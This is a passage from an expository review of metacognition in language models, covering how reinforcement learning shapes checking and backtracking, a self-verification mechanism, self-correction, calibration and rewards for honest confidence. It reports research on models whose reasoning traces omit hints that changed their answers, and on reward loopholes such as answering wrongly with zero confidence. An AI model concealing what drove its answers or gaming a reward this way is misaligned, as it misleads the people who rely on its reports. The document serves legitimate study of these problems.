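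To test whether these habits caused the difference, they first trained Llama on Countdown traces that displayed chosen behaviours, then applied reinforcement learning. Llama now matched or exceeded Qwen, and it did equally well when the traces ended in wrong answers. When the traces were the same length but filled with placeholder text, Llama scored 30 to 35 per cent, so the benefit did not come from simply writing more. During reinforcement learning, Llama checked and backtracked more, while the other two behaviours declined.

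The starting model matters because the policy gradient can only reinforce behavior that already appears in some of the model's successful attempts. Suppose training consists of eight attempts at each of 1,000 problems. A model that backtracks once in 10,000 attempts will do so 0.8 times on average, and the attempt in which it does may fail. A model that backtracks once in 20 attempts will do so 400 times on average, which gives training many more chances to reinforce backtracking.

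Developers can also change the starting point by changing the training text. When Gandhi and colleagues gave Llama more pretraining on mathematical web pages selected for these behaviours, it again improved like Qwen. These results may not generalise, because the experiments used only two small models and one puzzle, Countdown, a search task in which backtracking is unusually valuable. Kou and colleagues also found that automated judges can reverse trends that human labels show. This affects Gandhi and colleagues' counts of behaviours, but not the results of the priming experiments, which rest on puzzle scores.

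Late in training, Qwen stopped writing out checks, such as noting that 8 × 35 is too high, and just tried one combination after another until it reached the target. It still had to recognise the right answer, but it no longer described doing so. Explicit checking seems to have been more useful while the model was learning the task than after it had learned it.

### Checking a result and tracking progress

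DeepSeek's example shows why checking is only part of monitoring. The model reached a correct fourth-degree equation, so checking each step would find no error, but the equation is hard to solve for *x*. A person who noticed this might treat *a* as the unknown instead, since the equation is only quadratic in *a*. It factorises as (*a* − *x*² − *x* − 1)(*a* − *x*² + *x*) = 0, and the first factor gives the answer, *x* = (√(4*a* − 3) − 1)/2.

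Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, call these two activities verification and evaluation. Verification is checking whether a particular step or conclusion is correct. Evaluation is judging whether the reasoning as a whole is making progress, and whether to persist or change strategy. The student at the chessboard was evaluating when she gave up her list, because she could have counted every square correctly and still seen that it was the wrong method.

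Kargupta and colleagues drew 28 elements of reasoning from psychology research and looked for them in about 170,000 traces from 17 models and in 54 recordings of people thinking aloud. They marked where each element appeared and validated the annotations against human judgements. Every model backtracked in more than 80 per cent of its traces. In a smaller, hand-annotated set, clear signs of self-awareness, such as assessing one's own knowledge, appeared in 49 per cent of human traces and 19 per cent of model traces.

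One of their problems asks whether dominoes can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. The human solver noticed that the missing corners have the same colour and that every domino covers one square of each colour, and finished in 166 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 took 7,632 tokens, repeatedly recounting the colours along the diagonal and returning to ideas it had already examined. The annotators often saw models check a claim, fail to use the result, and later check the same claim again. This is verification with little evaluation, since a model that kept track of its progress would not need to settle the same point repeatedly.

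In the November 2025 version of their paper, Kargupta and colleagues stated that reinforcement learning produces verification but not metacognitive monitoring. They inferred this from other studies, including Gandhi and colleagues', and from their own finding that monitoring appeared in only 8 per cent of traces. They didn't train any models to test it. In their 2026 revision, they treat the origin of each behaviour as an open question, and their figures show a smaller difference between people and models. The table gives average scores, from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present), on problems that both people and models attempted, adjusted for trace length.

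| Behaviour | People, right answer | People, wrong answer | Models, right answer | Models, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Evaluation | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| Backtracking | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

Models evaluated their reasoning more than people did when they got the answer right, and slightly less when they got it wrong. This comparison is rough because people probably leave some of their thinking unsaid. The comparison among the models' own attempts is more informative, and it shows that they checked their reasoning less when they got the answer wrong. This could mean that models fail to notice when their reasoning is going wrong. It could also mean that checking works, because an attempt in which the model catches its error ends up among the right answers.

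The revision also found that models verified and evaluated much less on open-ended problems, such as dilemmas, than on problems with definite answers, while people monitored themselves about equally on both. The models may have acquired the habit from rewards for checkable answers, which would explain the difference, but open-ended problems also offer fewer things to recalculate.

Some models apparently have reasoning abilities that they don't use without prompting. Kargupta and colleagues identified which sequences of reasoning elements were associated with success on each type of problem, then placed written advice based on them before the problem. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points among the most capable models, and by 18.8 points on dilemmas. It fell by 3.6 points among the weakest models, perhaps because they couldn't follow a plan and solve a problem at the same time. In Nelson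 and Narens's terms, the advice supplied some of the control that the capable models had not exercised on their own.

### How a small model checks its answer

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, studied what happens inside a network when it checks its work. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown using DeepSeek's recipe. By the end of training, in every trace, the model tried a combination, calculated the result, and wrote either "this works" or "not" followed by the wrong number, so the researchers knew exactly where to look for the decision.

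Just before the model wrote its verdict, a simple classifier applied to the network's internal activity detected whether the attempt had reached the target, with more than 90 per cent accuracy in most layers. Pushing the activity in the direction the classifier had found made the model misreport both successes and failures.

The check depends on attention heads, the components that let a language model use information from earlier in its text. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 attended substantially to the target number in the prompt when the model had found a correct solution. Their output activates units in later layers that make words such as "success" more likely. Switching off the later units lowered the model's confidence in its verdict but did not change the verdict. Switching off the 33 heads, or just three of them, almost always made the model reject correct solutions and keep trying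 new combinations indefinitely.

The base model had a similar mechanism before reinforcement learning. Disabling the 33 heads also stopped it from recognising correct solutions, but disabling only the three had less effect. Lee and colleagues suspect that training strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in a few heads. This agrees with Gandhi and colleagues' finding that training amplifies behaviours the model already has. In a larger model, a 14-billion-parameter version of R1, disabling similar heads usually caused only a temporary mistake. The model rejected the correct solution, then wrote "Wait", found that the numbers did match, and accepted it, so larger models evidently have more than one way to check.

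This check passes the test that Xie's add-on monitor failed, because altering the signal changes what the model does. It does less well on the condition about private information, because the model only compares a number it has just written with a number in the prompt, which any reader could do. The check also doesn't cover the arithmetic. In Lee and colleagues' example, the numbers are 20, 14 and 40 and the target is 28. The model calculates 40 − 14 − 20 as −10, when it is 6, and correctly reports that it hasn't reached 28. It then finds 40 × 14 / 20 without noticing the earlier error. Lee and colleagues chose Countdown because the target is in the prompt. Most problems give the model nothing to compare its answer with, so it would have to check them some other way.

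### Whether the checks change anything

Kou and colleagues tested whether "wait" responds to errors at all. They took the opening steps of a solution, made a second copy with one arithmetic mistake in it, and had a model continue from each. Then they recorded whether the model wrote "wait", "actually" or a similar word within two sentences. If *H* is the proportion of flawed openings that trigger such a word and *F* is the proportion of sound ones that do, the results give two measures:

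*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)  and  *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. *d*′ measures how well the word "wait" separates flawed openings from sound ones, and a lower *c* means that the model writes it more readily in either case. Suppose a model reacts to 50 per cent of errors and 10 per cent of sound steps, and more training raises these rates to 80 and 30 per cent. *d*′ rises slightly, from 1.28 to 1.37, while *c* falls from 0.64 to −0.16. Nearly all the extra reactions to errors would then come from the model's greater tendency to write "wait" after any step, whether sound or flawed.

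Reinforcement learning made OLMo-3's use of the word more sensitive to errors, and it also made the model use the word more readily. So the word carries some information about errors. However, the researchers inserted the mistakes used in the test, so the test shows that the model can spot an error in text it is continuing, which is a little different from detecting an error in its own calculation.

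Other studies that Kou and colleagues cite report mixed results. Kang and colleagues found in 2025 that what models write after first reaching an answer mostly confirms it. Wang and colleagues found that preventing models trained with reinforcement learning from writing words like "wait" reduces their accuracy only slightly. However, Boppana and colleagues found in 2026 that turning points in the text occur where the network's internal activity shows a change in its predicted answer.

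Checking can be useful even if it usually confirms the model's first answer. If that answer is right nine times in ten, a perfect checker would confirm it nine times in ten. The important measure is how often the model confirms wrong answers. If it confirms them as often as right ones, its checks aren't detecting errors. A changed answer doesn't prove that the check was good either, since the model may have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

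### Right answers with wrong reasons

A model can also reach the right answer through a trace that does not support it. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by training small language models on artificial school mathematics problems in which a program can check every step. Although all the training traces were valid, 31.6 per cent of the correct answers on the hardest test problems came with invalid traces. More than half of these invalid traces had no errors of grammar or arithmetic, but used the wrong quantities.

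The checker is strict. If two quantities both equal 21 and the model uses the wrong one, the trace fails even though the sum is right. Some of the invalid traces may therefore contain a slip that doesn't affect the answer. Strict checking explains the next result less well. Puduppully and colleagues trained other models on traces from completely different problems. These models still solved 82 per cent of problems of familiar difficulty, although none of their traces was valid. On the hardest problems they got about 17 per cent right, close to what a model would get by always answering zero, while the model trained on proper traces got 58 per cent.

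The small models evidently needed the content of their traces only for hard problems. Even then, the traces did not have to be fully correct. A model trained on lightly scrambled traces reached 60 per cent accuracy on the hardest problems, although every trace it wrote failed the check. Puduppully and colleagues used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, and their models had only 124 million parameters, so the percentages may not apply to large reasoning models. Those models probably also write traces that are useful but invalid, because an outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct.

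Even a valid trace may leave out what determined the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the correct option was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on new questions, and wrote plausible explanations that did not mention the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions, some with an added hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25 per cent of traces and R1 in 39 per cent. Outcome-based reinforcement learning made models mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off below 30 per cent.

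These results limit what we can conclude from reading a trace, but they don't show that the checking in it is fake. The hints were shortcuts that a model could use without writing anything down, but a model doing a long calculation has to carry results forward over thousands of tokens, so it needs to write many of them in the trace. To find out which checks a model relies on, Kargupta and colleagues propose testing one element at a time, for example by changing the result of a check and seeing whether the final answer changes.

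*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports that R1 also failed to keep to a limit on thinking tokens when the prompt gave it one. The failure could be one of monitoring, if the model has no good estimate of how much it has written, or one of control, if it has an estimate but doesn't act on it. Guo and colleagues report that R1 does use fewer tokens on simple problems than on complex ones, though it still sometimes overthinks simple questions. It may be responding to how hard the problem looks without tracking how much it has written.

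### Self-correction without outside feedback

The most direct test of whether a model can check itself is to have it review its answer without telling it whether the answer is right. Jie Huang and colleagues did this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), before current reasoning models existed. On grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 after one round of review and to 89.0 after two. Some earlier papers had reported improvements, but their experiments used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising.

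A little algebra shows how demanding the test is. If a model starts with accuracy *p*, repairs a fraction *f* of its wrong answers and spoils a fraction *s* of its right ones, its accuracy after the review is

*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

Accuracy improves only if *f*/*s* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). For a model that starts at 95.5 per cent, the repair rate has to be more than 21 times the spoiling rate. GPT-4 could therefore have lost accuracy even if it was considerably better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

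In 2024 Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model to correct its own answers with a method called SCoRe. They had found that a model trained on examples of its own successful corrections tended to give its best answer first and then not revise it. SCoRe therefore trains the model in two stages. In the first, the model learns to improve its second attempt while keeping its first attempts close to those of the original model. In the second, training rewards both attempts and adds a bonus when the second is better than the first.

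| Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics | Before SCoRe | After SCoRe |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt correct | 52.6% | 60.0% |
| Wrong answers that became right (share of all problems) | 4.6% | 5.8% |
| Right answers that became wrong (share of all problems) | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| Second attempt correct | 41.4% | 64.4% |

The model corrected only a few more answers than before, and most of the improvement came from no longer making correct answers wrong. A model that never revised its answers would also have avoided that mistake, but its second score would have equalled its first. The 4.4-point gain from the first score to the second means that the trained model could identify, to some extent, which answers needed changing.

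Reasoning models now do much of this reviewing within a single trace, before they answer. The small model in Yang and colleagues' experiment gained much less from it when it had no human solution to consult. OpenAI's October manuscripts suggest that stronger models do better, but the manuscripts don't isolate the effect of self-correction, because an agent that runs a proof checker such as Lean gets feedback from outside its own reasoning.

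The 2023 conclusion therefore no longer holds in general, but review can still do harm. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes studies in which prompting a model to reflect improved its reasoning. It also cites work by Lu and colleagues in which reasoning models reinforced their own errors through faulty reflection and stated false claims with high confidence. A model that makes a mistake because of a false belief will often rely on the same belief when it checks its work, and will then confirm the mistake.

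## Whether models can tell when they are right

A model can improve its answers by reviewing them only if it can tell the wrong ones from the right ones. To measure this ability, researchers collect a confidence score for each answer and compare it with whether the answer was correct. The score may be a percentage the model states or a figure researchers calculate from its token probabilities. Either kind of score can match the model's overall accuracy on average without helping to identify which answers are wrong.

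### Calibration and sensitivity

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, states 70 per cent confidence every time, and gets 70 right. It is perfectly calibrated, because its stated confidence matches its accuracy. But its confidence doesn't help a user find the 30 wrong answers.

Model B also gets 70 right, but it assigns 90 per cent confidence to each right answer and 60 per cent to each wrong one. It is badly calibrated, since none of its answers at 60 per cent are right. But it has perfect metacognitive sensitivity, the measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

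| Measure | Model A | Model B | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.115 | 0 |

Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. For model B, this is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25. AUROC measures sensitivity as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so it responds to both calibration and sensitivity.

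Model B's fault is easier to repair, because anyone with a record of its past results can read its 90 as 100 and its 60 as 0. Relabelling cannot help model A, which gives every answer the same confidence. An outsider who knew only model A's overall score could also have given the figure of 70 per cent. Good calibration alone is therefore weak evidence of monitoring, which requires information that an outsider lacks.

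### Comparing confidence with performance

Sensitivity depends partly on the task, because nobody can tell lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Psychologists allow for this with signal detection theory, which applies to tasks with two possible answers, such as judging whether a light flashed on the left or the right. The theory assumes that each flash produces a noisy impression and the impressions from left and right flashes form two overlapping bell curves. The distance between the curves' centres, in standard deviations, is called d′. With a d′ of 1.5, an unbiased observer is right 77 per cent of the time.

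The same impressions can supply the observer's confidence, since an impression far from the boundary between the two answers is unlikely to be misleading. An ideal observer would use this information fully, but a real one may lose some of it. Researchers therefore estimate the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the real observer's pattern of confidence, and call it meta-d′. If d′ is 1.5 and meta-d′ is 0.9, the observer's confidence is only as informative as that of an ideal observer who is right 67 per cent of the time. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the M-ratio, here 0.6, which measures metacognitive efficiency.

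An M-ratio of 1 means that confidence reflects all the information used to produce the answer. The ratio can exceed 1 if confidence also reflects additional information, as when a person notices a slip just after responding. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends this framework for AI systems wherever it applies, but warns that recent work has challenged the long-held view that the M-ratio does not depend on performance or on a general tendency to be confident.

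The M-ratio has proved difficult to apply to language models. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) originally reported M-ratios for four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One comparison was between the base version of Llama 3 and a version trained to follow instructions. According to Liu and colleagues, the paper originally found that the M-ratio was slightly lower after instruction training, especially on scientific questions.

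Cacioli dropped the M-ratios in a later version of the paper. The models had answered open-ended factual questions rather than choosing between two fixed answers. Without that choice, d′ and meta-d′ have to be calculated from the same table of confidence and correctness, so their ratio is close to 1 whatever the model does. In another revision, in July 2026, Cacioli corrected the scoring because the automatic scorer had missed many correct answers inside longer sentences. For one model, it had missed 53 per cent of the answers that people judged correct.

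The revised paper uses a measure that does not need two alternatives:

metacognitive information = *I*(correct; confidence) / *H*(correct)

*H* is the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct, and *I* is how much knowing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. The result is 0 for model A and 1 for model B. Cacioli calculated confidence from the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer.

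| Model | Accuracy on TriviaQA | Metacognitive information on TriviaQA | Metacognitive information on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 47.8% | 0.300 | 0.145 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-trained | 58.4% | 0.263 | 0.157 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-trained | 56.0% | 0.206 | 0.085 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-trained | 62.7% | 0.151 | 0.108 |

The base version of Llama does better than the instruction-trained version on one set of questions and slightly worse on the other, so these results don't show that instruction training generally reduces sensitivity. The results are also provisional because the corrected scorer still rejects some right answers. The evidence about overall confidence is clearer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compared base and instruction-trained versions in three model families and found that instruction training raised confidence without a corresponding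 gain in accuracy.

Sensitivity matters most when a model can leave questions unanswered. If Gemma answers only the half of the TriviaQA questions it is most confident about, its accuracy rises from 62.7 to 80.1 per cent. Under the same rule, the instruction-trained version of Llama rises from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent, overtaking Gemma.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A model may have useful information about its own errors and still answer every question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame this on the way developers train and test models. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

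Pretraining explains some errors of this kind. It pushes a model towards calibration, because a model that gives too much probability to some group of statements could predict text better by giving them less. But some facts follow no pattern and may appear too rarely in the training text for the model to learn them. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but that phrase doesn't appear in its training text in the places where the model lacks the answer.

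Later training could teach the model to abstain, but usually doesn't reward it for doing so. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −*c*, and "I don't know" scores 0. A model that is right with probability *p* will score *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average if it answers. This is more than 0 when

*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*).

If the penalty *c* for a wrong answer is 1, the model should answer when its chance of being right is more than one half. If *c* is 9, the chance must be more than 90 per cent. Under ordinary grading *c* is 0, so any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks grade this way, giving no credit for admitting uncertainty.

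The models from the earlier example illustrate the effects and limits of a penalty. The table assumes that each model answers only when its stated confidence is above the threshold.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0% | 70 | 70 |
| 1 | Above 50% | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | Above 67% | 10 | 70 |
| 3 | Above 75% | 0 | 70 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, the scores don't show that model B can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. With a penalty of 1, model B still answers all 100 questions, because it puts 60 per cent confidence on answers that are certain to be wrong. This poor calibration lowers its score by 30 points. When the penalty is high enough, it skips exactly the questions it would get wrong. Model A can only answer all the questions or none, so a penalty can make it stop answering but can't help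 it pick out the questions it would get wrong.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in the question. For a threshold *t*, the correct penalty for a wrong answer is *t*/(1 − *t*), which is 3 for 75 per cent, although their paper prints 2. They want the established benchmarks to adopt this, since developers who compete on those benchmarks would otherwise still gain by training models to guess. Their argument explains why a model would guess even if it could recognise its guesses, but it does not establish how well models can recognise them.

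### A reward for honest confidence

Instead of making the model choose between answering and abstaining, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had it state a confidence with every answer. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), uses this reward:

*R* = *a* − (*q* − *a*)²

Here *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. If the answer is right with probability *p*, the average reward is

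*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The model's average reward is highest when its stated confidence, *q*, equals its chance of being right, *p*, because the second term is then zero. If that chance is 70 per cent, the average reward is 0.49 for a stated confidence of 70 per cent, 0.45 for 90 and 0.40 for 100. When *q* = *p*, the average reward is *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model also does best to give the answer that is most likely to be right.

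If training rewarded only accurate confidence, the model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence. Adding a reward for right answers closes this loophole when the penalty is squared, but not with every penalty that encourages honesty. With a logarithmic penalty, a model with a 30 per cent chance of being right would score about −0.31 on average by answering honestly, but 0 by giving an answer it was sure was wrong and stating zero confidence. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so it can outweigh the reward for a right answer.

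Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question came with several paragraphs of text, but they had removed one or both relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They compared RLCR with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards, and with a second network trained to judge the ordinary model's answers. The last two columns show averages over six other sets of questions.

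| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same model, judged by a second network | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

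After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). When Damani and colleagues instead used the probabilities of its answer tokens as the confidence, the AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.72, so the model still had some information about which answers were right. Ordinary training had not rewarded it for stating that information.

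RLCR improved both calibration and sensitivity, with almost no loss of accuracy. The model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a confidence, but most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Leaving out the analysis raised RLCR's calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding an analysis to the ordinary model lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

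It is less certain that RLCR taught the model to monitor itself. On HotpotQA, a careful reader might notice that the relevant paragraph was missing and infer that the answer was probably wrong. The second network, which saw only the question and the written solution, did almost as well there as the model. In a separate experiment on mathematics, it did better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against the model's 0.67. The model had a clear advantage on the unfamiliar sets of questions, where it may have been using something that wasn't in the text. Even there, its confidence was off by 21 percentage points on average, and it was sometimes highly confident in answers that contradicted each other.

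### What a model learns when it predicts its own accuracy

Researchers were training models to estimate their own accuracy before reasoning models existed. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models judge whether a proposed answer was true or false, and used the probability a model assigned to "true" as its confidence. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. A model that does this well might be detecting whether it knows the particular answer, or it might have learned which subjects it is bad at.

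Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, tried to tell these possibilities apart. They tested ten small open models on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic, each with four or ten options. The models answered without writing any reasoning, so their success depended mainly on what they could recall or work out immediately. The researchers defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the right option.

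Researchers first asked each model to state its chance of being right. The correlation between stated confidence and accuracy averaged 0.04, so the statements were almost useless for predicting accuracy. The researchers then adjusted each network and added a probe, a simple component that converted the network's internal activity into a confidence score. They trained this system to predict the original model's accuracy. On topics excluded from training, the correlation rose to 0.73, and every model improved. Some of the gain may come from the change of method, since the first figure relied on the models' statements and the second on a probe.

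The training objective was accuracy, but the probe often predicted something else. Yax and colleagues also calculated how consistent each model's answers would be if it answered the same question many times:

consistency = 1 − *H*/log *M*

*M* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is highest when all options are equally likely. Consistency is 1 if the model always picks the same option and 0 if it picks at random. These examples show how consistency can differ from accuracy on a question with four options.

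| Model's probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% on the right option, 1% on each of the others | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 97% on a wrong option, 1% on each of the others | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 25% on each option | 0.25 | 0 |

On medical questions, the confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with the consistency of its answers (0.94) than with their accuracy (0.81). It was often very confident on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25 per cent, the level of a random guess, though its true accuracy was lower on many questions. On arithmetic, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

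Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely each test resembled the training data. The arithmetic test used easy multiplications, and the model had trained on harder multiplications and on easy additions and subtractions. The medical test covered whole fields missing from the training data, such as ophthalmology. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic also followed consistency when they answered science and medicine questions. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence matched consistency rather than accuracy.

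The models also learned to follow consistency early in training, and later learned how accurate they were on particular kinds of question. Yax and colleagues call the first skill first-person metacognition, because it relies on the model's own state, and the second third-person, because an observer could acquire it by watching the model succeed and fail. The third-person skill resembles that of the payoff learner in the opt-out tests, which had learned which tones usually led to bad outcomes. It fails the transfer condition because it worked only near the training data.

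Consistency is a better candidate for monitoring because it concerns the model's own processing, and the ability to follow it carried over to new subjects. The researchers also tried a probe halfway through the network, in case the original was only picking up the answer probabilities just before the output. The correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55, but confidence still followed consistency. However, the training had left the adjusted networks unable to answer questions, so each was estimating the original model's success rather than its own. The experiment also didn't test whether the signal could guide a choice.

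DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays, an error it could have detected by checking whether its answers agreed. That check would not detect a false belief that leads to the same wrong answer every time. Yax and colleagues suspect that no internal signal can reliably detect such beliefs, because a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. People may have a similar limitation. Yax and colleagues cite an experiment by Baptiste Caziot and Pascal Mamassian in which people's confidence in what they had seen reflected the consistency of their judgements more closely than the accuracy of those judgements.

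These results come from small models that answered without reasoning. Reasoning gives a model another way to detect a confident mistake, because two lines of argument may lead to different answers, but it also gives the model more opportunities to commit to a wrong answer.

### Whether reasoning makes confidence less informative

*A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models*, by Sha and colleagues, reports five experiments on 17 models from five series. Larger models reasoned better, but their confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In some series, the smallest models had the highest metacognitive sensitivity. The paper attributes this to long, deterministic reasoning traces, which improve answers but make them harder for the model to evaluate. Small models that were trained on large models' traces also lost sensitivity.

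A model's own text could cause this. Once a trace has settled on an answer, the model gives that answer a high probability when repeating it at the end, whether or not the reasoning was sound. Damani and colleagues noticed this effect when they tried to use token probabilities to measure confidence. It would make right and wrong answers look equally certain, and it would be stronger in more decisive traces.

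The evidence for a general trade-off is still narrow. Liu and colleagues point out that Sha and colleagues tested only digit-manipulation tasks. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues found in *Thinking Out Loud* that both reinforcement learning and training on other models' reasoning traces can improve the calibration of stated confidence on reasoning tasks. This is compatible with the loss of sensitivity, because a model that had been equally overconfident about everything would become better calibrated just by lowering all its estimates, without getting better at finding errors.

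Larger models can also rank differently on accuracy and sensitivity. Among the 20 models in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, GLM-5 came first for accuracy but ninth for sensitivity, while Claude Haiku 4.5 came thirteenth for accuracy and second for sensitivity. Such rankings call for caution. Cacioli's earlier version also found that the most accurate models had the least informative confidence, but correcting the scoring errors weakened this pattern on one set of questions and eliminated it on the other. The most accurate models also make few mistakes, which leaves fewer cases for testing whether they can recognise one.

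### Training a model to report what it knows

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked a model a factual question in one conversation and asked whether it knew the answer in another, so it couldn't base its claim on an answer it had just written. They measured sensitivity with type 2 d′, which uses the same formula as the test of the word "wait". *H* is how often the model claims to know the answers it gets right, and *F* is how often it claims to know the ones it gets wrong. A value of 0 means the claims carry no information. Type 2 d′ is different from meta-d′ and doesn't adjust for how well the model performs on the task.

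The table shows three leading models from late 2025. The middle columns follow from the accuracy and error rates in the paper.

| Model | Accuracy | Claims to know answers it gets right | Claims to know answers it gets wrong | Type 2 d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85.2% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |

Claude and GPT had almost the same sensitivity, but Claude was more reluctant to claim knowledge. It denied knowing 16 per cent of the answers it got right, compared with 5 per cent for GPT. This reluctance makes Claude seem much better than GPT at recognising the limits of its knowledge when only the wrong answers are counted. Any measure of how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly has this weakness, because a model could reduce its rate to zero by refusing every question, including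 those it would have got right.

Park and colleagues then trained smaller models to judge more accurately whether they knew an answer. Their method makes many copies of a model with small random changes, scores each copy, and moves the model towards the changes that scored well. A copy earned 2 points for a right answer it claimed to know, 0 for a wrong answer it claimed to know, and 1 for any answer it said it did not know, right or wrong. If the reward had depended only on accurate claims, a model could have earned full reward by answering everything wrongly and truthfully saying it did not know. RLCR closes a similar loophole.

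| Model | Type 2 d′ before training | Type 2 d′ after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 |

The trained models reached about the same sensitivity as GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they may not be equally good at monitoring. They got only 42 to 61 per cent of the questions right, so many of their mistakes were probably on subjects they knew almost nothing about. Such mistakes are likely to be easier to recognise than the rare mistakes of a model that is right nine times in ten.

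Two further tests suggest that the models had learned more than how to reply to one particular question. In the first, Park and colleagues told the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to say "I don't know" if it didn't know an answer, an instruction that had not appeared in its training. It answered or abstained appropriately on 78 per cent of questions, up from 60. In the second, they taught the smallest Qwen model some facts about invented events, then used only ordinary trivia to train it to report its knowledge. On questions about the invented events, its d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65, while its accuracy stayed at about 51 per cent.

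The model couldn't have learned from earlier training which invented facts it tended to get wrong, because it had never practised judging its knowledge of them. The result therefore meets the condition about transfer better than third-person knowledge of familiar subjects does. However, we would also expect this result from a model that had learned to report how settled its answer was, since it would answer consistently about facts it had memorised but not about those it had forgotten. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by teaching a model some invented facts, along with falsehoods about the same events that it will repeat consistently, and testing whether it claims to know both.

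## Acting on self-assessment

A model that can identify its doubtful answers must still choose whether to check an answer, start again, hand the question to someone else or accept the risk of being wrong. Checking and retrying take time and computation, so low confidence alone doesn't determine the choice.

### The value of computation

Around 1990 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating the decision to think further like any other decision. An agent should carry out a computation only if it expects the result to improve its choice by more than the computation costs. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, give the definition in this form:

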